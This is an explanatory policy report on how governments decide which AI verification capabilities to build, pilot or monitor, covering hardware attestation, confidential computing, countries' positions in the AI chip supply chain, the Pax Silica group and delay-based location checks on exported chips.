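# How a government chooses which AI verification capabilities to build, pilot or monitor

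## What is AI verification, and why does a government have to choose?

AI verification is any process in which one party uses evidence to check another party's claim about its AI hardware, models or use. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. A state can be both at once, as when two countries check each other under a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, covers claims about how many AI chips are in use and where they are, what data went into a model, and whether a system follows the protocol its operator declared. Most of the interest in verification comes from rule-making, because few companies or countries will accept a limit on their AI work if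 they cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping to it.

Suppose the operator of a data centre, a building full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, tells a regulator that its chips run only one model, which the regulator has approved. Going by the way Baker and colleagues break such problems down, the regulator would have to believe four things:

- the answers leaving the building come from the approved model and not from an altered copy;
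- the approved model has the properties for which the regulator approved it;
- no chip in the building spends part of its time on other work;
- the operator has no undeclared chips elsewhere, doing what the rule forbids.

Undeclared chips fall outside the claim, which concerns one building, but the regulator presumably cares about them because an operator could otherwise escape the rule by renting a second site. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. For example, even perfect proof of which model answers customers is of little use if a fifth of the chips train something else at night.

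Most of the difficulty is in proving the word "only". Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that positive claims are easier to prove than negative ones. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it once, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to provide a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Similarly, the operator can easily show that the approved model runs in its building, but to show that nothing else does, it has to account for all the chips, all the time.

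An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and the results supply grounds for approving the model. Verification establishes that the model in service is the one that was tested and that the reported result is genuine. A government can have either without the other. Baker and colleagues note that it could have a perfect set of tests but no confidential way to run them, or not know about a hidden model that should be tested. Testing the public version of a product can't replace verification, because the operator may run other models privately, and may recognise a test and tailor the answers to it.

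*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) divides verification more finely. In its setting, the prover operates a cluster of AI chips and the verifier is an auditor. The paper separates three jobs: capturing raw evidence about what enters and leaves the data centre, comparing that evidence with the operator's declarations, and judging whether the declared work obeys the rules. Someone must also write the rules, but that is not part of verification.

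### Checking with and without the prover's help

Harack and colleagues call verification unilateral when it needs no help from the prover, as with satellite imagery and intelligence operations. In cooperative verification, the prover takes part and tries to show that it is complying. Unilateral verification has sometimes been enough. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspection system because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet under construction.

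Computation is much easier to hide than a fleet. A satellite photograph might reveal a second data centre, and so help show whether the operator has undeclared chips, but it cannot show which model is running inside. Harack and colleagues therefore expect unilateral methods to be of limited use for rules about computations, though they would still make it harder for a state to file incomplete declarations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives unilateral methods somewhat more weight in a report of August 2026. Its researchers argue that cooperative checks at declared sites help only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared sites. They add that if governments wanted a deal before the cooperative technology was ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the verification.

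### Why secrecy makes checking hard

Sending an inspector is an obvious cooperative method, but it achieves little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) explains that a person standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The inspector would need the code, the users' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the operator guards them more closely than almost anything else it owns.

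Harack and colleagues describe this as a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance can also leave the prover more exposed. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material the check collects, and what the other side's spies already know. This tradeoff has hindered verification before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. For AI, a register of every chip's location would be an excellent check on declarations, but a military that depended on those chips might see it as a list of targets.

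The verifier also has secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself have to contain such knowledge. A prover who sees the questions in advance can also prepare a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. A good check therefore has to protect both sides' secrets, and proposals for doing this often include two hardware features.

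Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it runs. It relies on a secret key inside the chip, which the chip's owner can neither read nor overwrite. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software each time it starts. That software can record what the chip loads and sign the record with the key. A verifier who checks the signature knows which chip produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The data-centre operator could use this to show that a given chip loaded the approved model. The verifier still has to trust that nobody has extracted the key or secretly switched the feature off. They also have to trust the manufacturer, which in typical designs decides which system software counts as approved. Baker and colleagues would add random physical inspections wherever the chip can reveal tampering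 but not prevent it.

Confidential computing goes further, using hardware protection to let code run on data that the machine's operator cannot read and to let outsiders confirm which code ran. For example, an AI developer and a government tester could both read a test program and agree to it. The developer would then supply its model and the tester its questions, both encrypted, and the hardware would unlock them for that program alone. The program would produce a score, with a signature to show that the agreed code computed it, without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind, and Harack believes others could apply the approach at scale today.

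He limits that judgement to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. Chip companies designed confidential computing for business customers, and he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that its confidentiality would hold against every state. A regulator checking a domestic cloud company can therefore find the tool useful, even though it would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival powers. Who is likely to cheat matters as much as the technique, and differs between governments.

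### Why a government cannot take up everything

Ideally, a verifier would use many independent checks at once. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, which rely on security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually combine all six so that each compensates for failures in the others.

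Hardly any state could do that alone. A whistleblower programme needs a law and jurisdiction over the people who might come forward. A network tap needs physical access to the data centre. A new security feature needs the cooperation of a company that designs AI chips, and few countries have one. A government's options depend heavily on which parts of the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the services people use, it can reach through law, physical access or bargaining.

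People and money are also scarce. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had so far spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical verification research aimed at international coordination. He put the number of full-time engineers at about 15, spread over fewer than a dozen projects. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and acknowledges that he is "talking our own book". He has a reason to count low, because a new investment looks more important in a tiny field. IFP gives a higher figure of "barely 50 people" working on technical verification by some optimistic measures. That figure may include more kinds of work than full-time engineering. The two figures are not fully independent, because IFP's researchers thank Milton for comments on their report.

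Both are rough estimates, but even the larger one describes a small field. By Milton's count, a ministry that hired five experienced engineers would employ a third of the world's supply. Equipment is also expensive for such a small field. IFP's researchers say that a single state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack-scale system costs over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. If Milton is right, one such cluster could cost more than the field has spent so far.

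A government also can't settle the choice by asking experts, because they disagree about what will work. For verification mechanisms inside AI hardware that rival states could rely on, the UN board reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years for work up to production at scale, to total impossibility. A government that waits for experts to agree may have nothing ready when it needs a check, but if it commits early, it may pay for something that never works.

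Meanwhile, demand is rising. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

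Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want mechanisms prepared for later use and are not calling for a change of pace now. Fortune (2026) described the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. The word "verification" does not appear in it, but the signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. If each will slow down only when the others do, each needs a way to check that they have. Both Milton and IFP's researchers take the letter as a reason to develop verification. That inference is fair, but it doesn't favour any particular technique. The signatories also addressed their request to Washington, not to the many governments with far less influence over AI companies.

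### Build, pilot or monitor

A government short of money and engineers can leave a verification technique alone or choose how far to commit to it.

Building a capability means committing funds, staff and legal powers to operate it. A whistleblower programme is a candidate because it requires no new technology, and Baker and colleagues describe it as relatively simple, with precedents, and ready to implement. The government would protect employees who report violations and give them an office to report to. If the data-centre operator were secretly training a second model, any engineer involved could report it. How well the programme would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people the violation requires and how loyal they are. A small group of committed staff might keep quiet.

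A pilot is a limited trial whose result decides whether to build. Milton's company is preparing one in Sheffield to verify inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. He suggests that AISI review the work from outside, and perhaps try to disguise training as inference to test whether the checks detect it. Officials in London could use the results to help decide whether to build, provided they had settled beforehand how much successful disguise would lead them to decide against it.

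Monitoring a technique means following its progress without funding it, and stating which events would reopen the decision. It is separate from observing compute use, which means watching what computers do. Zero-knowledge proofs are suited to monitoring. They prove mathematically that a computation ran as declared, without exposing the model or the data. An operator could use them to prove that an answer came from the approved model without asking anyone to trust its chips. However, generating the proofs takes too much computation. From results published in 2024, Baker and colleagues calculated that proving the output of one mid-sized language model took about 803 seconds per token, or fragment of text, on a chip that could otherwise produce 668 tokens per second, an overhead of roughly 500,000 times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) still describes proof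 generation as computationally demanding. It also finds that the most demanding step varies with the proof system and the length of the input, and that researchers often report speed-ups for single cryptographic operations whose effect on the total is unclear. A government monitoring these proofs would therefore do better to reopen its decision when the total computation needed to prove a large model's output falls below a threshold set in advance, rather than when researchers announce faster components.

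## How does a government work out where its country sits in the AI supply chain?

A country's position in the AI supply chain consists of the links its government can reach through law, physical access or bargaining. This position is easy to misjudge, so the government has to go through the chain link by link and ask what it could do at each. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is a national effort to build AI models for robots and industry using Japanese engineering and factory data, but its planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that the project will therefore remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

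### Who holds each link

The chain begins with the equipment that makes chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses ASML as an example of industrial strength that gives a country leverage. Chip factories also need many other products, and Brookings lists optics, measuring instruments, wafers, materials and production equipment that the American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

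American companies dominate the design of AI chips. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which Nvidia supplied the processors for 52 per cent of tracked AI infrastructure projects. The count gives a small national cluster the same weight as an enormous one, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's share of chips.

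Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. The largest of these is TSMC in Taiwan. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute (TBI) report by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026). China is investing heavily to catch up but still lacks the scale and technical maturity.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. South Korea leads production through SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron is the other large producer. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging, which adds to the dependence on Taiwan.

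Data centres are somewhat more spread out. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Song and colleagues put about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else, mostly in Europe. Only 32 countries have AI-specific data centres. Song and colleagues also state that the two leading countries control more than 90 per cent of capacity, slightly more than they host on these figures. The difference may come only from the data, but a country can also control capacity it doesn't host, because American cloud companies own data centres in many other countries. These companies are still expanding. Brookings puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

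The United States and China also lead in frontier models, the most capable ones. According to South Korean science ministry figures reported by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. The count probably overstates South Korea's position, because a good model counts the same as a world-leading one, and Brookings judges the Korean models to be behind the best American and Chinese systems.

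Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, cross borders far more easily. Chinese developers offer some that are close to the frontier at very low cost, and France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates (UAE)'s Falcon are also well known. Market share matters less at this link than at the others, because a developer's government can't recall a model after publication, and downloads don't show who is running it or where.

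The last link is deployment, the use of models in products and public services. Every country deploys models, mostly using technology from abroad. Chatham House describes the EU's member states as "overwhelmingly dependent" on large American companies for cloud services and frontier models. A deploying country still decides what to buy and on what terms, which gives a large market like India more leverage than a smaller one like Kenya.

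### Four tests of position

Market shares show which countries matter at a given link in the supply chain, but a government also needs to know what it could do at that link. It can find out by applying four tests: territory, legal reach, inspection and replaceability.

Territory is the simplest. Either the factory, data centre or development team is in the country or it isn't.

Legal reach is whether the state's law binds the firm. This can depend on location, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi falls under Emirati law. It can also depend on where a company is based. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data they store in other countries, which Chatham House describes as a growing concern even among allies. US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology,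 so a sale between two other countries can need US permission. Two or three governments may therefore have legal authority over the same machine.

A state passes the inspection test only if it has both a legal right of entry and the technical tools to learn something once inside. It can usually inspect only facilities on its own territory, but a contract can sometimes allow inspection elsewhere. Song and colleagues recommend that governments write audit rights into long-term agreements with foreign AI companies, which would give a buyer some access to systems it doesn't host.

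Replaceability affects a state's bargaining power. If others could not replace an activity within a few years, the state that hosts it can ask for something in return for supplying it, including evidence. The period should be at least as long as the state would need to set up a verification capability, because leverage that runs out sooner is of little use. Current market share is only a rough guide to replaceability. Buyers of extreme ultraviolet machines have no other supplier. The UAE is attracting very large data centres with cheap energy and capital, but companies could put their next ones in Norway, Saudi Arabia or France, which Song and colleagues name as countries with similar advantages.

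### When the answers diverge

A planned supercomputer in India shows that the four tests can give different results for the same facility. In February 2026, the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set it up with an Emirati university and Cerebras, an American chip company. Joshi explains that the money is Emirati and the chips are American, but the facility must follow Indian rules, including a requirement to store data in India.

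India clearly passes the territory test. Its law covers the site and the data, but G42 also answers to the UAE, and Cerebras and its chips come under American export law. The US government could cut off spare parts and upgrades even if India objected. Indian officials could enter the building if a statute or the contract allowed it, but they would need the chip designer's help to get trustworthy evidence from inside the chips. On replaceability, India could probably find another investor and G42 another host. Joshi cites reports that G42 plans a network of such facilities, which it would build, own and operate for national governments. Neither India nor G42 could easily replace the American chips. A government that looked only at the computer's location would greatly overestimate India's position.

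The gap between using a technology and controlling it can be even wider for models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the US government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. A European health ministry that relied on either model would have lost access, even though it used the service in its own offices and under its own procurement rules.

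### Seven countries compared

The table applies the tests to the most important AI activity in each of seven countries. The inspection column lists the access that the activity's location makes possible. Whether officials may use that access depends on statutes and contracts, which each government's lawyers would have to check. The last column is a judgement about the next few years.

| Country and activity | On its territory? | Does its law reach the firm? | Can it physically inspect? | Could others replace it within a few years? |
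|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: extreme ultraviolet lithography | Yes | Yes, though US export rules may also apply | ASML's Dutch sites, but not machines in foreign factories unless the host agrees | No |
| Taiwan: fabrication of advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes, though US rules also govern the sale of many of the chips | Factories, but not chips after export | No |
| South Korea: high-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes | Factories, but not memory after export | Only partly |
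| UAE: large data centres with American chips | Yes | Yes for the site, but US law also covers the chips and the American companies | The buildings; the computing only with technical help from operators and chip designers | Probably, in other energy-rich countries |
| UK: AI research and data centres, often foreign-owned | Yes | Yes for work in the UK, but American parent companies also answer to US law | UK premises, but not the parent's sites abroad | Data centres, yes; research teams, more slowly |
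| India: a state-backed computing facility and a very large market | Yes, but the leading foreign models come from abroad | Yes for local operators and data; weakly for foreign developers | The state-backed facility; foreign clouds only under statute or contract | The computing, yes; the market, no |
| Kenya: use of AI services | The use, yes; much of the computing, no | Yes for local data and buyers; weakly for foreign developers | Local sites only | Yes |

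The Netherlands and Taiwan have the strongest bargaining positions in the table, but both have less authority over a machine or chip once it has been exported. By then it is in someone else's building and under another country's law. Taiwan is also unusually exposed because it depends on foreign designers for its orders and on ASML for its machines, and Chatham House notes the risk of instability between China and Taiwan.

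South Korea is active in more links of the AI supply chain than any of the other six, with memory, chip fabrication at Samsung and a fair number of AI models. In June 2025 it announced a $75 billion investment in domestic AI. The strategist leading the effort has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part depending on a foreign company or government. That seems unachievable while Korean projects use Nvidia's processors, but a strong position in a few links may be enough for verification.

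The UAE has bought its way into a good position in the AI supply chain, but largely on American terms. Joshi reports that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Abu Dhabi will host a one-gigawatt cluster under Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners, so Emirati officials will have physical access to the site. The country at first worked with both American and Chinese companies, but moved closer to Washington after the Biden administration placed it under export restrictions in 2023 because of its Chinese ties. Song and colleagues describe the current partnership as one in which the UAE gets secure access to American computing in exchange for accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

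The British government's AI action plan already sorts computing power into categories that fit the tests: capacity that the state owns or allocates, private capacity in the UK, and capacity abroad that it reaches through partners. The government could order inspections of its own machines, but it would need a statute or an agreement to inspect private ones. Abroad, it could inspect only what its partners allowed. Ownership matters for research too. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House now calls the UK's failure to keep it a major strategic loss. Britain's bargaining power over the laboratory fell even though it stayed in the country.

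India's national computing facility had 38,000 AI processors in early 2026, all from American companies. The government has also committed more than $10 billion to a domestic chip industry, though Joshi finds limited results so far. India's main strength is as a customer, because a company that wants access to its 1.4 billion people has a reason to accept Indian conditions on data and, potentially, on evidence.

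Kenya has little computing capacity of its own. Microsoft and G42 have a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data-centre campus there and a cloud region for East Africa. If they build the campus, some computing that now takes place abroad would move to Kenyan territory, where officials could in principle visit it. Kenya would gain little control over the chips and models, because a foreign company would still supply them. According to Song and colleagues, Kenya's influence comes from its data-protection rules, its procurement standards and the terms it negotiates with such investors.

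### What the published maps count

Several organisations have already mapped countries' positions in AI, although not for verification. Most of them assess a state's "sovereignty", meaning how freely it can make its own choices about AI. This only partly overlaps with what a verifier needs to know.

The country table from Chatham House gives each state's 2024 rank in the Global AI Index, which scores 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment. It also lists each state's motives for building domestic AI, such as national security or economic growth. The UK ranks fourth, South Korea sixth, India tenth and the UAE twentieth. The ranks reflect general strength and the motives reflect what a government wants, but a government can't tell from either which firms its law can reach. The table also omits Kenya, the Netherlands and Taiwan, even though the last two are home to ASML and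 TSMC, the paper's best examples of leverage.

Song and colleagues come closer to mapping a country's position. They divide AI into seven layers (computing, energy, data, models, applications, talent and governance) and ask whether a government controls each one, steers it through rules and purchasing, or depends on others. They also make a distinction that is useful for inspection, between a state that negotiates its dependence, for instance by developing a system jointly, and one that adopts foreign systems wholesale and can barely modify or audit them. However, the computing layer covers both chips and data centres, so a country that makes indispensable machinery is hard to tell from one that rents out server halls. The report is also rather optimistic about well-managed dependence, and it thanks staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies of the kind that sell to dependent states,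 for their advice.

Joshi, at the Carnegie Endowment, compares only India and the UAE and gives no scores. Her method is the best of these at showing when control is divided, because she asks who pays for a facility, who supplies it and whose rules apply. It is also the slowest, since someone has to repeat the work for every country and large project.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI supercomputers that are publicly owned or partly public. China has 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, East Asia and the Pacific without China 27, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. Ranking the regions by computing power would give a different order. China has twice as many of these machines as North America but only about a fifth of the computing capacity of the United States. The two measures differ because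 the count ignores the size of each machine and leaves out purely private clusters, which make up most of the world's capacity. The count also excludes planned systems, which matters a lot for the UAE, and the regional totals don't show figures for individual countries. Stanford HAI recommends treating the figures as a proxy for high-end capacity, not a full measure.

The same index counts laws that require companies to keep data in the country. By 2024, East Asia and the Pacific had 77 such laws, sub-Saharan Africa 71, Europe and Central Asia 66 and North America three. Together with the supercomputer figures, these counts suggest that having legal reach over data is separate from having computers. The counts don't show whether anyone enforces the laws.

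The maps differ most visibly on the UAE. Chatham House says the country aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. Song and colleagues think it has turned reliance into a "managed asset", while Joshi writes that its efforts deepened its reliance on Washington. All three can be right, because the UAE has considerable bargaining power when a deal is made and much less once its data centres depend on American chips. The later period matters more for verification because that is when the checks have to run.

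None of these maps has a separate category for the right to inspect. A ministry can take capacity figures from Stanford HAI or Epoch AI and use Joshi's questions about ownership, but it will have to work out its inspection powers itself.

Chatham House also proposes four strategies for states outside the two superpowers. They describe what a government might do about its position, and each affects the tests differently:

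- To specialise is to become indispensable in one part of the chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. It makes the state harder to replace. Chatham House advises governments to audit their supply chains, concentrate on one or two niches and take powers to block foreign takeovers.
- To align is to commit to one superpower's technology in return for access and better terms, as the UAE has. The state gets capacity on its territory but accepts more of another country's law, and it suffers if that country's priorities change.
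- To share is to pool money, rules and bargaining with other states, as EU members do. Small states gain legal and market power that none would have alone, provided they trust one another enough to act together.
- To hedge is to combine suppliers from several countries so that none can hold the state captive, as Japan and Singapore try to. It takes a lot of technical expertise and can make every supplier suspicious.

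A country can combine these strategies. The Netherlands specialises through ASML and shares through the EU. Kenya fits the scheme less well. It has no indispensable industry and hedging is expensive, so its main options are alignment or a regional group.

### What Pax Silica changes

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that coordinates policy on AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Its members include South Korea, the UAE, the UK, India and the Netherlands. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan as a guest and the Netherlands as a founder, but Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* says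 the Netherlands joined only in June 2026. Kenya was not among the states that joined that month.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists South Korea, the UAE, the UK and India among them. According to Open Magazine, the Netherlands was due to sign the following week.

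Joining the group has so far not changed a member's answers to the questions about territory, legal reach and inspection. Membership doesn't change where factories are or give a state the right to enter another member's data centre. Bean acknowledges that critics call the group non-binding, but considers it the best available way to pursue American aims. The November declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, but doesn't specify how members will carry out their commitments.

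Membership could give a government better information. The State Department has proposed a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, that would combine shipping records, customs declarations and cryptographic checks on shipments. Bean thinks real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. A state on a shipping route might then see evidence it could not collect alone, while customs decisions would stay under national law. The funding is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that awards are capped at $50 million each, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. By 17 November, the outlet had been unable to confirm a recipient or a start of operations. It also could not establish how much of a separate $250 million fund, announced in March, Congress had approved or the department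 had spent.

Membership of the group also affects a country's bargaining power. Together, the members hold lithography, chip design and most high-bandwidth memory, which outsiders could not replace for years. But a member that coordinates its export policy with Washington has less freedom to use its own link in the supply chain as leverage. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar signatories from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States, but could not determine whether the department would ever send it. Brookings sees China's new AI cooperation organisation, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica, as the immediate target, but notes that the wording is broad enough to cover independent projects among middle powers. That might conceivably include a shared verification body outside American leadership.

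MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica statement in June that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that, before the November signing, EU governments complained of vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy. A government that expects to need new powers to inspect data centres should check what it has signed before it drafts the law. It would also be wise to record membership separately from the four tests, as a source of supply and information that depends on US goodwill.

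## What can states that make or export AI chips verify?

A state that makes or exports AI chips can try to check how many chips a factory produced, who received them, where they are now and what their owners use them for. This gets harder as a chip moves away from the factory. Most recent work concerns US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and several other countries. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Sales records can't settle such a case, because they show only where the chips went first.

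### Location, end-user and end-use checks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the checks that an exporting state could introduce within about a year. It divides them into three kinds. Location checks establish whether chips are still where the licence allows, end-user checks establish who is really buying or using them, and end-use checks establish whether the purpose is permitted.

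| Check | What it covers | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Location: whether the chips are at the approved site | High, mostly labour | Too expensive for routine use |
| Remote video inspection | Location, without a visit | Lower than a visit | The operator can stage or fake the video, including with AI |
| Delay-based check | Location of running chips, in almost real time | Relatively low, because the chips already have the necessary features | Little information during shipping and storage |
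| Enhanced customer check | End user: hidden ownership links to restricted companies | Exporters need specialised screening platforms | Works before the sale but can't monitor the buyer afterwards |
| Comparison with public records | End use: whether the declared purpose fits the customer's business | Mostly the exporter's time | Tests whether the story is plausible, not what the chips compute |

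Avellar suggests using delay measurements to check the location of most chips and having inspectors follow up anomalies. She also argues that a check can be worth having even if smugglers sometimes evade it, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. That argument is reasonable for export controls, which can succeed by stopping most smuggling, but weaker for a treaty under which one hidden cluster could be a serious violation.

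### How a delay measurement locates a chip

In a delay-based check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. In general, the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip.

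The chip may be much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the round-trip time, because indirect cable routes, waits at routers and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all add delay. The operator can also delay the reply on purpose but can't make the signal travel faster. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence".

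Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, which is more than 2,000 km from mainland China. A reply to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in mainland China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including part of southern China. But it could also be near the landmark with a slow connection, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate further.

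The 200 km figure also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if a state could build a private radio or satellite link, the verifier should treat 10 milliseconds as a limit of 1,500 km. That limit would still exclude mainland China in the Singapore example.

Extra landmarks narrow the location because the chip has to be within every landmark's distance limit. For example, suppose two landmarks are 1,200 km apart and each measurement puts the chip within 700 km. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area 200 km wide and about 720 km long. A third landmark, off to one side, could reduce the length. A landmark close to the chip usually helps more than several distant ones, since a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of that landmark.

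IAPS researchers Brass and Aarne proposed the method for AI chips in 2024. A later technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns it into seven steps:

1. The verifier rents landmark servers in existing data centres, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks exchange messages with each other over known distances, to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
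3. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall so that the chip and the landmarks can communicate.
4. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer installed. An ordinary processor usually handles the messages for the AI chip, so the designer must prevent it from copying the AI chip's secret key.
5. Each landmark measures the round trip several times, typically 20, and keeps the shortest result, which congestion has affected least.
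6. The landmarks sign their distance estimates and combine them into a probable region. The method still works if an opponent controls a small share of the landmarks.
7. The verifier repeats the measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The second step makes the result more precise but less certain. The outline proposes a distance curve that about 95 per cent of the test measurements fall under, so the verifier no longer relies on physics alone. An opponent with an unusually direct cable could make the chip appear closer than it is. According to the outline, such attacks are possible but expensive, and other network evidence could expose them.

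Published tests suggest that the method can usually identify the right country. The outline cites accuracy within about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar results in the United States with 450. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the result was 79 km for a chip with landmarks nearby and 298 km for one whose nearest honest landmark was further away. Europe and the United States have dense networks, so an exporting state would need to test the method in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf. An error of 100 km is also a problem near borders. The Taiwan Strait, for example, is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The outline suggests more landmarks or authenticated satellite positioning for such sites.

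The biggest technical worry is that someone could extract the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who did so could fake the chip's location. For example, a smuggler could leave a small device holding the key in Singapore to answer the landmarks while the chip worked in China. Scher and Thiergart think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering, at least where the opponent is a state.

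The method looks cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of IAPS, estimates that setting up and maintaining a software version would cost under $1 million for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that figure and their estimate that the network would need several dozen landmarks, so it adds no independent evidence for either. Investigating the alerts would presumably cost extra.

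### Checking customers and uses

A location check would miss a company that keeps its chips in Singapore and rents them over the internet to a restricted Chinese customer. The exporting state would have to find out who the company's customers are.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has given exporters a list of warning signs. According to a law firm's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, they include a buyer with almost no online presence, an unknown delivery address, and a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the United States tightened its controls. These signs are easy to look for, but a well-prepared front company can avoid most of them. The enhanced checks in Avellar's report also search company filings for hidden owners.

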